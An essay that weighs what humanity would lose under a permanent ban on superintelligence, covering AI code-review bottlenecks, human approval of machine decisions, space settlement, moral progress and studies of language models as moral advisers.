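Software is an early test because AI now writes much of the code, while a colleague traditionally checks each change before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer, and they did so in ten months.

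The number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that human reviewers commented on also fell, from about 39 to 21 percent.

By a rough calculation from these figures, careful review grew only about as much as the number of reviewers. Twenty-one percent of 3.1 is 0.65, compared with 0.39 at the start, so the number of changes with a written human comment rose about 1.7 times. If the company had required comments on the same share of changes as before, it could have made only about 1.7 times as many changes without finding more review time.

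The share of changes that developers had to reverse did not rise, so quality did not visibly suffer. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and problems that build up slowly, and they studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers using the full range of tools, including agents that work alone, saved 180 percent more sets of code changes. But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that users can install.

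In their model, AI output is useless until someone reviews it, so the need for review grows as AI produces more work. They estimate an elasticity of about 0.25 between the work arriving from one stage and the human effort at the next, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. They also find that human effort carries about a quarter of the weight at each stage. With these two numbers, the ceiling formula implies that an unlimited supply of work from one stage would raise the next stage's output by at most 59 percent.

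Demirer and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because they fitted a simple model to the effects of one early tool. Newer agents also help with later stages, so the bottleneck may move. Customers' limited time and attention are an obstacle as well as review, and would remain one for a superintelligence. The number of new apps rose in most of the online stores the researchers examined, but total use of new apps did not.

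### Approving in batches or by sampling

Programmers disagree about whether a person should take part in every code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes one company's instruction to its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Other programmers insist that a person should remain responsible at every step. The study also warns that large numbers of AI-written changes can tire reviewers until they skim or skip the work.

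One possible compromise is for humans to check a random sample of the machines' decisions. If one decision in 100 is bad, a reviewer who checks 300 has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad decision. This holds whether the machines made 10,000 decisions or 10 million, so output can grow without more reviewers. Sampling works much less well for rare disasters. If one decision in a million is bad, the reviewer needs to check about three million for the same chance. The machines will already have carried out the unchecked decisions by then, so the harm may have happened.

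Approving decisions in batches saves time when the decisions are alike. A bank officer could approve 100 small, similar payments together faster than by opening each one, but could miss a harmful payment among 99 harmless ones. If software picks out the unusual payments for the officer to read, the officer depends on it to recognise them.

People can also approve general rules and limits, as a company's board approves a budget without reading every receipt. Aguirre's plan allows for this, since he would let some tools act alone if their makers could guarantee limits on what the tools do. A sensible system might combine these methods, with people checking a sample of routine, reversible decisions and individually approving dangerous or permanent ones. With s at 0.5, the ceiling would rise from five to twenty times present output if this combination cut the human-only share of spending from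 20 to 5 percent.

Humans remain in control under such a system only if reviewers understand enough to object and can stop a decision before it does harm. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled while commented reviews stayed at about three a month. Because an approval without comment may follow careful reading or none at all, these counts don't show whether reviewers understood what they approved. Managers could find out by planting deliberate errors and recording how many the reviewers catch, much as airports test baggage screeners with false images of weapons. If reviewers missed most of the errors, the economy would have exceeded the limit on its growth because people had given up control.

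### Poverty and abundance

A twentyfold rise in income would roughly match what Americans have gained since the 1870s. Growth of 2 percent a year for 150 years multiplies income about 19.5 times. Someone who lives on $3 a day would have $15 after a fivefold rise and $60 after a twentyfold one, if the gains reached everyone in proportion. Ending extreme poverty therefore does not require unlimited growth, but it does require that poor people share in the gains.

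Most people might have a better chance of sharing in the wealth if human work stayed necessary. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if some tasks always require humans, machines become so plentiful that their owners' share of income falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to workers. If machines do every task, the owners' share rises to 100 percent. Most people would then depend on investments or government redistribution. Jones notes that there would be an enormous amount to redistribute, and that rich countries already redistribute a good deal. The high pay under a ceiling on AI might also go mostly to a small group of licensed approvers, unless many people could qualify for the work.

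In an economy whose growth is limited by human decision-making, goods that need almost no human time, such as software and films, could become nearly free, while anything that requires a person's attention would become relatively expensive. Land and raw materials would stay scarce with or without superintelligence.

For people who are poor now, how fast the economy grows matters more than how large it can eventually become. An economy takes about 150 years to grow twentyfold at 2 percent a year, but about 31 years at 10 percent. If tools could bring most of the faster growth before the tasks left to humans began to hold it back, today's poor would lose fairly little from a ban on superintelligence. If growth stayed near 2 percent when superintelligence would have raised it to 10, several generations would live in poverty that faster growth might have ended.

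## Settling space with human-controlled machines

Slower growth on Earth would delay expansion into space, where the possible loss is largest. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) estimates that humanity uses about 12 trillion watts of power. The Sun emits about 30 trillion times as much. Whether people could use that energy or reach other stars without superintelligence depends on how far they want to go.

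*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the most detailed engineering case for expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know how easily aliens could have reached Earth, so they worked out how humanity might launch machines at every galaxy within reach. They assume that people can eventually copy anything found in nature and that "any task that can be performed, can be automated". The table is based on their figures, except for the crewed ship, which is an illustrative example.

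| Stage | Energy | Materials | Autonomy needed | Could human crews with tools do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and settlements in the solar system | About 3 billion watts to begin, then sunlight | Metal and rock from Mercury, moons or asteroids | Machines that mine and build within set limits | Probably |
| A crewed ship to the nearest star | 5.7 × 10^22 joules, or 150 years of humanity's present power use | About 63,000 tonnes, mostly fuel for braking | Equipment that works for decades, with a crew to make decisions | Possibly, once space industry is large |
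| Probes to other galaxies | 10^29 to 10^30 joules | Much of Mercury, for solar collectors | Complete independence for millions of years | Crews could not; probes with fixed programs might |

### Industry in the solar system

Armstrong and Sandberg propose taking Mercury apart in 31 years and turning half of it into collectors that orbit the Sun, an arrangement called a Dyson swarm. Work would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet, supplying about as much power as three large nuclear reactors. A tenth of that power would launch mined material into space, where factories would take five years to make it into collectors. The collectors would beam power back to the mines to speed up the work. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, the first square kilometre of panels would yield about 670 square kilometres of collectors in five years.

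None of this obviously needs superintelligence. Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could set up a small mine on Mercury with present technology, though at great cost. Adding full automation is the difficult part, because people could not inspect everything the machines built. If ten billion inspectors shared a complete swarm, each would be responsible for about four million square kilometres, an area larger than India, so they would have to approve designs and check samples instead.

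Human checks would slow the work, but perhaps not by much on the scale of history. If they slowed it so much that the number of collectors doubled only every five years, the swarm would take about 280 years to complete. Settlers could also live comfortably in space with far less than a complete swarm.

Distance makes human approval harder because a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions. A machine there that needed approval from Earth would wait 6 to 44 minutes for each answer, so at the longest delay it could take only about 33 approved steps a day. That is enough for choosing where to dig, but the wait is far too long for stopping a drill that is about to break. If crews on Mars made those decisions, a rule requiring human approval would work much as it does in a factory on Earth.

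### Ships to nearby stars

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is about 4.24 light years away, according to Lightspeed, a science fiction magazine. A reply to a question sent from there to Earth would take eight and a half years to arrive. People on Earth could approve a mission and its general rules, but someone or something on the ship would have to make every later decision.

Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a ship carrying couples, life support, a large database and a factory would already be a self-replicating machine, because its passengers could have children and build more ships. They consider such a ship impractical because it would weigh thousands of tons and accelerate slowly, and its crew would face many social problems.

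If such a ship travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, the trip would take 42 years, so people who left in their twenties would arrive in their sixties. If it weighed 5,000 tonnes on arrival and had the efficiency that Armstrong and Sandberg assume for a nuclear fission rocket, fuel for braking would bring its launch weight to about 63,000 tonnes. A launcher that wasted half its energy would need as much as humanity now uses in 150 years. A complete Dyson swarm could supply that energy in less than a thousandth of a second.

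The passengers also limit how fast the ship can accelerate. At an acceleration equal to Earth's gravity, it would need 35 days to reach full speed and would cover about 300 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun in that time. A laser or particle beam would have to push it for that whole distance. This would require enormous energy and reliability, but not clearly superhuman intelligence.

Star travel could also undermine the ban. A colony at Proxima Centauri could build a superintelligence, and people on Earth wouldn't find out for more than four years. A government that wanted to forbid superintelligence forever might therefore forbid interstellar colonies too, even if tools made them possible. Armstrong and Sandberg expect a dominant group to consider sending "police probes" ahead of anyone trying to escape its control. These probes would have to recognise and stop forbidden projects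 without consulting people on Earth, and might need the same combination of abilities that the ban outlaws.

### Probes to other galaxies

For the longest journeys, Armstrong and Sandberg replace the crew with a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself from asteroid rock. A launcher powered by the Dyson swarm fires it towards another galaxy, and a rocket slows it down on arrival. The machine then copies itself, builds collectors around a star and sends probes to the galaxy's other stars. Two or three rounds of copying would reach nearly every star.

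The version with fission rockets weighs 35 tonnes at launch and travels at half the speed of light. Sending two probes to each of 116 million galaxies would take half an hour of the swarm's output. Fusion rockets would allow 80 percent of light speed and bring 762 million galaxies within range, and launching the probes would take six hours of output.

Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg argue from nature that one is possible, since an acorn weighing a gram can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. But an acorn needs soil, water and air, and its ancestors had a very long time to adapt to them. Their upper limit for a replicator is a 500-ton design that Robert Freitas published in 1980, which would need only basic AI and take 500 years to copy itself. With replicators that heavy, the fission launches would take 938 years of the swarm's output. If superintelligence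 is necessary for the small version but human engineers could build the large one, forgoing superintelligence would add centuries to the launches but would not put the galaxies out of reach.

Armstrong and Sandberg are least sure about the design's rocket efficiency and the risk from dust. At these speeds, even a tiny grain could destroy a probe. If space held ten times as many large grains as they assume, leaving our small group of galaxies would be difficult.

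Researchers disagree about how much AI the replicators would need. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) treats an autonomous, AI-run space industry as the threshold for expansion. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) considers large self-replicating probes feasible within "immediate human capacities". The engineer Alex Ellery, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), thinks complete self-replicating machines are feasible. He reports that his group has 3D-printed electric motors, though a motor is still far from a machine that turns an asteroid into copies of itself.

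No one could supervise these probes. The nearest large galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so an instruction from Earth would arrive at least five million years after the event that prompted it. People's only control would be to approve the program before launch. Aguirre's rule might allow a probe that followed a narrow, fixed program, but the probe would also have to repair itself, find a suitable star and work with rock that nobody had examined. The more unforeseen problems it could handle, the closer it would come to the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence that he would prohibit.

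A mistake in the program could spread with every copy, and people could not recall the probes. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* argues that designers can prevent copying errors from accumulating. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan also limits these errors because it needs so few rounds of copying. Neither approach protects against a mistake in the original program.

Human-controlled machines might reach other galaxies without ever bringing people there. Ord thinks journeys between galaxies would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. A probe might carry stored minds instead, but brain emulation may never work, and a tool-only settlement might ban it.

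### Doubts about settling space

Sceptics think people may never settle space, with or without superintelligence. Nobody has been born off Earth, and the longest spaceflight lasted 437 days. Gravity on Mars is 38 percent of Earth's, and no one knows whether children could grow up healthy there. Even a permanent base might never become more than the equivalent of an Antarctic research station, dependent on supplies from Earth and staffed by people who eventually go home.

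One commenter at Centauri Dreams sees no return on investment in a one-way probe to another star. Another points out that nobody knows whether real materials could survive the trip, or whether machines could keep copying themselves without the copies getting worse. Assuming a sufficiently advanced probe does not answer these doubts, because such a probe may be impossible.

Armstrong and Sandberg answer the objection about money well by pointing out that only one group has to want to go. A religious movement or a persecuted minority might pay for a trip that no investor would. They have no comparable answer to the objection about materials. Their method shows what known physics permits, and they acknowledge that some unknown limit on automation or reliability might rule out travel between stars.

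If the sceptics are right about the technology, people would lose nothing beyond the solar system by banning superintelligence, because nobody could have gone there anyway. If human engineers with tools could settle other star systems, a ban would delay settlement. People would lose the stars permanently only if settling them is too hard for humans but possible for a superintelligence, or if people enforce the ban by staying in the solar system. Nobody yet knows how likely a permanent loss is.

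### The cost of being late

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies are moving out of reach. Ord calculates that even a signal sent today at the speed of light could reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. This region holds about 20 billion galaxies, and its radius shrinks by about one light year each year, measured at the present scale of the universe. Because volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, the region loses about one in 5 billion of its galaxies a year, or roughly three.

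A delay of a thousand years would therefore put about 3,000 galaxies out of reach, or 0.00002 percent of the total. A million-year delay would put 0.02 percent out of reach, and a billion-year delay about 20 percent. Ord concludes that waiting is worthwhile if it even slightly improves the chance of success, the speed of the ships or the quality of the result. For a thousand-year wait, improving one of them by about one part in 5 million would be enough.

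People relying on tools might be later than that, but probably not late enough to matter. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How to end the time of perils*, estimates that at current growth rates humanity would have enough energy for intergalactic launches in about 1,500 years, or sooner with superintelligence. The estimate is rough and depends on growth continuing that long. Even if slower growth made the wait 100,000 years, the loss would be only 0.002 percent.

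Slow ships would put more galaxies out of reach than a billion-year delay would. A ship that maintains half the speed of light can travel only half as far as light can, and so can reach only an eighth of the volume. If human engineers never got past half light speed but a superintelligence could reach 99 percent of light speed, people would lose about 87 percent of the galaxies they might have settled.

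A civilisation that never left the Solar System would lose even more, because it would forgo nearly all of the Milky Way's roughly 250 billion stars. One that settled the whole Milky Way but went no farther would still have at most one in four billion of the stars within reach. The value of the rest depends on how many lives they could support and how much those lives count.

Ord's figures assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, has a constant strength. Recent results from DESI, an instrument in Arizona that maps galaxies, cast some doubt on that. According to *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026), the newer DESI data favour changing dark energy at 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on which other measurements researchers include. Physicists usually require 5 sigma to claim a discovery. If the acceleration ended, galaxies would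 stay within reach for longer, so delay would lose even fewer of them. But *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) includes one fitted model in which the universe may eventually collapse, which would limit the time anyone had to settle it.

### If other civilisations would use the galaxies

So far the calculation treats any galaxy that people don't settle as empty forever. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that other civilisations may settle it. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so if advanced life needs several unlikely steps, most of it should appear on planets that have had more time. That makes humans surprisingly early. They propose that this is because fast-expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and prevent newcomers from arising,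 so anyone who finds an empty sky must have come early.

In their model, such civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume. We do not see them because they expand so fast that they arrive soon after their light does. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. If humanity's share were similar, it would be at most about 0.15 percent of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts.

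The loss from staying home then depends on what the neighbours would do with that share. Let r be the fraction of it that they would take and v the value of their use compared with ours:

share of value lost = 1 − r × v

If aliens took 80 percent of the galaxies and used them half as well as humanity would have, the loss would be 60 percent of what humanity could have achieved there. If they used them equally well, the loss would fall to 20 percent. If their societies were full of suffering, v would be negative, and the loss would be greater than if the galaxies had stayed empty. Nobody has any evidence about alien values, so v is a guess.

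The value of r is nearly as uncertain. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) calculates how rare expanding civilisations must be if they have not already filled the universe. At a tenth of light speed, one launch per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by now. Near light speed, one per billion would be enough. If expanding civilisations are rarer than one per billion galaxies, the region within our reach probably contains fewer than 20, and slow ones might leave much of it unused.

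As Kipping acknowledges, observers can exist only where no one has yet taken over, so finding Earth untouched is weak evidence that expansion is rare. Hanson's argument is weaker if planets around small, long-lived stars cannot support advanced life, because humans then look much less early. Even if he and his colleagues are right, a thousand-year delay would matter little, because the earliest likely meeting with a rival civilization is 200 million years away.

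## Whether moral and philosophical progress needs superintelligence

The value of a settled galaxy depends on how its inhabitants treat one another. A civilisation that reached a billion stars and kept slaves around all of them would have done far more harm than one that never left its home planet. Critics of a permanent ban hope that a superintelligence would help people recognise such moral mistakes, including ones nobody has noticed yet.

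Anyone estimating the value of that help has to say what counts as moral progress without assuming that present opinions are right. Elizabeth Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, suggests looking at how a change came about. If people changed their norms because they learned something, we have reason to think the new norms are better. If a conqueror imposed the same norms, their adoption would give us no reason to trust them. Anderson says people can learn by correcting their biases or through "experiments in living", in which they try a new arrangement and find out how it works. Her test still requires some moral judgement, since someone has to decide which attitudes are biases, but people with different moral theories can apply it to the same history.

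### What held back abolition and concern for animals

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown doubts that slavery lasted because people failed to see that it was wrong. In the 1770s the British blamed American planters for it and American patriots blamed British merchants, so both sides must have thought it was blameworthy, yet very little changed. Brown compares slavery with eating meat, which he thinks people know to be cruel and unnecessary. The comparison fits meat-eaters who agree with him, but many others would deny knowing that eating meat is cruel and unnecessary.

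A lack of facts was a minor obstacle to abolition. Campaigners circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold, but Brown says they were mostly making visible what everybody already knew. Their most damaging factual mistake was to expect slavery to decline once Britain abolished the slave trade. After Britain did so in 1807, they took about ten years to begin pressing for emancipation. A superintelligence might have foreseen the error, but so might economists with plantation records and good forecasting tools.

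Facts matter more in the dispute over animals, because nobody knows for certain which species can suffer. Tool AI can find patterns in animals' behaviour and nerve activity, but more data may not settle whether a given pattern involves any feeling, because that is partly a philosophical question. A superintelligence might add more here than it would have to the case against slavery.

Bad reasoning also helped slavery survive. Its defenders said that captives taken in a just war could lawfully have been killed, so enslaving them spared their lives. By the later eighteenth century many people regarded this argument as a convenient fiction, and Brown thinks the change in opinion mattered. But Anderson (2015) concludes from the history of American abolitionism that traditional arguments, including the Golden Rule, were largely ineffective against biases rooted in racism and inequality. Chatbots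 can already list objections to an argument in seconds. A superintelligence could expose bad arguments faster than people can and might raise considerations that no one has thought of, but neither it nor a chatbot helps much if the listener has a strong interest in not being convinced.

Brown puts most weight on motivation. He thinks people seldom act on their principles unless doing so also serves something else they care about. The Quakers, who supplied much of the abolition movement's organisation, first gave up slaveholding partly to reinforce their identity as a group. Thomas Clarkson, the leading English campaigner, was 23 or 24 when the movement began and saw it as a way to make his name. A superintelligence could motivate people by being extremely persuasive, though persuasion that works regardless of the evidence would fail Anderson's test. It could also make good behaviour easier,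 for instance by working out how to grow meat from cells at a lower price than farmed meat. That is a well-defined problem in biology and engineering, so tool AI could probably do much of the research.

The last obstacle was power. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain used diplomatic and military pressure to make other countries give up their slave trades. Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century without this pressure. He says no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force, but this leaves out Haiti, where enslaved people won their freedom by revolt.

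A superintelligence could give that kind of power to reformers or to their opponents. If an aligned system had existed in 1780, the people controlling it would more likely have owned slaves than been slaves. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn that a dictator with a loyal automated army and police force would no longer depend on human supporters who might desert. Social movements have often succeeded because such supporters refused to obey.

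Movements can work out what justice requires as well as fight for it. Michele Moody-Adams, in *Making Space for Justice*, calls progressive social movements "wellsprings of constructive moral inquiry". After emancipation, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all experimented with systems of free labour. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that freed people's disputes over the terms of their work shaped how others understood freedom. She thinks people are more likely to correct a bias when everyone affected takes part. Brown notes that the abolitionists hardly asked enslaved people what they wanted. A superintelligence reasoning about justice would also need to hear from the people affected, and it could not make a decade of experience pass any faster.

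This is good evidence that a great moral change can happen without superhuman reasoning. But it comes mainly from abolition, and animals, unlike enslaved people, cannot join a movement or argue about the terms. Someone has to reason on their behalf, so better reasoners might matter more for them than they did for abolition.

### Questions that may be too hard for people

Philosophers have argued about the foundations of morality for more than two thousand years without settling them. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers compares his subject with mathematics. In 1900 David Hilbert listed 23 open problems, of which mathematicians have clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published a book on the problems of philosophy, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in it.

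Chalmers also cites a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments, about 47 percent of whom replied. On 23 of the 30 questions, the most popular answer had less than 60 percent support. On the basis of ethics, 26 percent favoured deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, 24 percent consequentialism, which judges them by results, and 18 percent virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Chalmers blames the weakness of philosophical arguments. He says an opponent can nearly always reject a premise without giving up much, so both sides end up with more sophisticated versions of their old views.

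The philosopher Colin McGinn suggests that some problems are beyond human minds, a condition he calls cognitive closure. Just as a dog can never understand algebra, people may never understand how a brain produces consciousness. Peter van Inwagen argues for a similar conclusion from probability. He reasons that humans are probably not far above the level of intelligence needed to answer the big questions, or they would have made more progress, and that it would be a coincidence if they were exactly at that level. He concludes that they are probably below it.

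Chalmers replies that humans seem just intelligent enough to answer a vast range of scientific and mathematical questions, slowly and with difficulty, and that philosophy might be another such subject. He thinks nobody knows whether it is, and that philosophers should keep working as if its questions were answerable. He adds that even if McGinn and van Inwagen are right, more intelligent machines, or people who had enhanced their own intelligence, might find the answers.

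If humans can answer these questions given enough time, a ban on superintelligence only delays the answers. If human minds are incapable of answering them, people will never have the answers unless they succeed in enhancing their minds. McGinn's main examples, such as consciousness and free will, are not themselves moral questions, but people need to understand consciousness to know which animals or machines can suffer.

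Part of the slowness may come from how philosophers work. Scientists build on one another's results without repeating every experiment. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) points out that philosophers are highly suspicious of taking other experts' claims for granted, which makes it hard to combine answers to small questions into an answer to a large one. Tools that tracked which arguments had survived criticism could help, though an opponent could still reject a premise.

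MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much more. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of new ideas and technology in less than a decade, with the greatest speed-up in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation. Philosophy could be one of them, since it needs few experiments. Their list of the last century's political and philosophical developments includes human rights, feminism, animal rights and new theories of justice, but also fascism and state communism. If ideas came faster, there would be more bad ones as well as good ones, and people would have less time to tell them apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through all of the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

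### Answers that nobody can check

People can often confirm a mathematical proof they could never have found. A computer can check the Lean proofs that OpenAI published with its model's manuscripts. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, the computer engineer Wei Dai points out that philosophy has no similar check. Someone can always add another argument or counterargument, and no fixed number of rounds is sure to settle the debate.

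He compares philosophy to a computer program that may revise its output at any time. The program solves a problem if it eventually settles on the right answer, but an observer can't tell whether the current answer is final. He uses "metaphilosophy" to mean the study of what people are doing when they do philosophy and how they ought to do it. He would like to understand it at least as well as people now understand mathematics or science.

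Without that understanding, people would struggle to tell whether a machine is doing philosophy well. Wei Dai divides the work into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both in response to past arguments. He thinks developers might be able to train a model to imitate how people evaluate arguments. The other parts look much harder, because a model would have few examples of original proposals to learn from and nobody can observe how a philosopher's way of thinking changes. A commenter suggested building many different models of philosophical reasoning and trusting conclusions that were acceptable under most of them. Wei Dai replied that they might all fail on a class of problems that no one had thought to test.

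AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* argues, more optimistically, that AI at or above the human level would be capable of both philosophy and wisdom. Even if that is true, people would need a way to tell a system that reasons well from one that only sounds convincing.

They could trust a system because it had been right about everything they could check, much as patients trust a good doctor. This might be reasonable, but they would gain less than if they understood the answer. Suppose a superintelligence tells a man that eating fish is wrong. He stops without knowing why, so he can't explain it to his children or work out whether the same reason applies to shrimp, and he has to ask again each time. The superintelligence can solve this by teaching him the argument if it is hard to find but easy to follow. If humans can't understand the argument, he can only defer.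 So people most need a superintelligence for the questions whose answers they are least able to understand.

When a moral mistake has victims, such as the fish, most of the value of correcting it comes from ending the harm, and a population that followed correct advice without understanding it could end the harm just as well. Brown agreed with his interviewer that an enslaved person would hardly care what motivated Clarkson. People lose more by deferring when the question is how to live their own lives, especially if they value working that out for themselves.

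### With and without moral truths

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In the 2009 survey, 56 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards this view and 28 percent favoured anti-realism.

If moral realism is true, everyone alive could be wrong about something important, and a permanent ban on superintelligence might leave the error uncorrected. But a superintelligence would help only if it could discover moral truths by reasoning and people then acted on them. Alignment could even hinder this, because a system that served people's present values would tell them an unwelcome moral truth only if they valued hearing it.

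For an anti-realist, moral progress usually means moving towards the values people would hold after careful thought, with accurate beliefs and without contradictions. A superintelligence could help by pointing out inconsistencies and predicting how a new law would affect people, but it would have no independent moral truth to report. If two people still wanted different things after years of careful thought, it could help them find a compromise, as a human mediator does. Without superintelligence, people with good tools could recover more of the loss if anti-realism is true, since the answer depends on what they themselves would endorse. They would still lose any facts that only a superintelligence could discover, such as whether insects feel pain.

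Disagreement among experts does not show which view is right. Chalmers has some sympathy with moral anti-realism, but he observes that it cannot explain why philosophers also disagree about moral realism.

### Moral advice from language models

In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor", a tool version of a superintelligent moralist. Users would give it their principles, and it would gather relevant facts, apply the principles without tiredness or prejudice, and recommend what to do, leaving the decision to them. Such an advisor would improve reasoning and supply facts but do little about motivation or power. It might have told a slaveholder that he was breaking the Golden Rule, but on Anderson's account he could probably have accepted that and kept his slaves.

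Some critics want an artificial moral adviser to question its user instead of giving verdicts. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes their argument that moral values change with experience and culture, so no program should act as a judge applying fixed rules. A Socratic adviser also partly avoids the problem of users deferring to it, because they have to find reasons they can accept.

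Language models are not yet consistent enough to serve as moral judges. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that adding positive emotions to moral cases generally made models more accepting and adding negative ones made them less so, reversing up to 20 percent of their yes-or-no judgements. More capable models were less susceptible, and human annotators showed no such systematic shift. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) also found that negative distractions made models less likely to choose helpful behaviour and positive ones more likely. However, it cites earlier experiments in which irrelevant details, such as the smell of cinnamon rolls, influenced people too.

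A model's moral judgement can also depend on how a user asks. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept the conflict in a story the same but varied how the narrator told it and how the model had to answer, such as whether it gave its verdict or its explanation first. The format affected which verdict the model reached and often whether it blamed the narrator. According to *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, a model can also give different judgements when someone poses the same dilemma twice. Results for more capable models suggest that developers may well fix much of this inconsistency, but a consistent model could still be wrong.

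These models can nevertheless change what people think. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules and the other from the total welfare an act would produce. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again after two more weeks.

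In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring a greater benefit, so following moral rules and weighing consequences lead to different answers. In the other ten, the benefit doesn't justify the harm, so both lead to rejecting the act. The researchers compared each person's answers across the two sets to score their reliance on rules and on consequences. By the standard method, someone who rejects the harm in five of the first ten and nine of the second ten scores 0.4 for consequences (0.9 − 0.5) and about 0.83 for rules (0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4)).

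Right after the discussions, the group with the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rules than the other group, and the group with the welfare-based chatbot scored 0.98 higher on consequences. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of each group scored higher than over 80 percent of the other group on the approach their chatbot had argued for. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. But people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so they may partly have remembered their earlier conclusions.

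A second experiment with 274 Americans included a control group that used no chatbot. Participants also rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and gun restrictions, which the chatbots had not been programmed to discuss. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot, by strengthening people's attachment to rules, made them less willing to vote for each of the 11. The welfare-based chatbot had no comparable effect. The researchers suggest that people who think in terms of rules see a new policy as a risk of doing wrong, so they prefer the status quo.

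The same model moved people towards two incompatible theories, so its persuasiveness is not evidence that either theory is correct. Lyu's participants talked to only one chatbot, and the effect may be weaker when people hear several opinions. In a military field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, robot teammates influenced moral choices as effectively as human advisers, but people often returned to their first preferences when they heard a different recommendation. A tool-only society could reduce the danger by giving people advisers that argue for opposing views, although someone would still have to choose which views to include.

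### A mistake that lasts

Slow growth does most of its harm while the economy is catching up, but a mistaken value can do harm for as long as people hold it. Suppose an economy takes 150 years to grow twentyfold and then stays at that level, and civilisation lasts a million years. Even if the first 150 years were worth nothing, only 0.015 percent of the total value would be lost. A moral error that wasted 1 percent of every year's value would lose about 67 times as much. This comparison counts all years equally and assumes that slow growth only delays prosperity. That assumption would be wrong if the economy stopped growing at a permanently lower level.

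Superintelligence could help people find such an error, or it could make the error permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that regimes have always struggled to keep their supporters loyal over generations. AI could store and copy a regime's values exactly, and AI officials might never abandon them. If the values were wrong, no group inside the system would object to them as the Quakers objected to slavery. People under a tool-only settlement could also hold on to bad values for a very long time, as past societies did with slavery, but each generation would have a chance to reject them.

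Wei Dai fears that a powerful civilisation guided by wrong philosophical ideas would waste an astronomical amount of value. As one response, he considers protecting the slow human process of doing philosophy, if necessary by coordinating globally to stop technological progress until people understand that process better. His concern is a reason to delay superintelligence until people can recognise good philosophical reasoning in a machine.

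## Extinction risks in a world without superintelligence

A society can take its time over moral questions only if it survives. Banning superintelligence would remove one possible cause of human extinction, but people would still have nuclear weapons, the knowledge to engineer diseases, and whatever dangerous technology they invented later. An aligned superintelligence might have protected them from these threats. The loss from a tool-only settlement therefore depends partly on how dangerous the world would be without superintelligence, and on whether people could make it safer themselves.

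### How risk adds up over centuries

The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given period if it has not happened already. The catastrophes that matter here are existential ones, meaning human extinction or the permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential. If the hazard rate is r per century and never changes, then

chance of surviving n centuries = (1 − r)^n

and humanity lasts about 1/r centuries on average. With r at 1 percent, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.99^10, or 90 percent, and the average is about 100 centuries. With r at 1/6, the chance is only 16 percent and the average is about six centuries.

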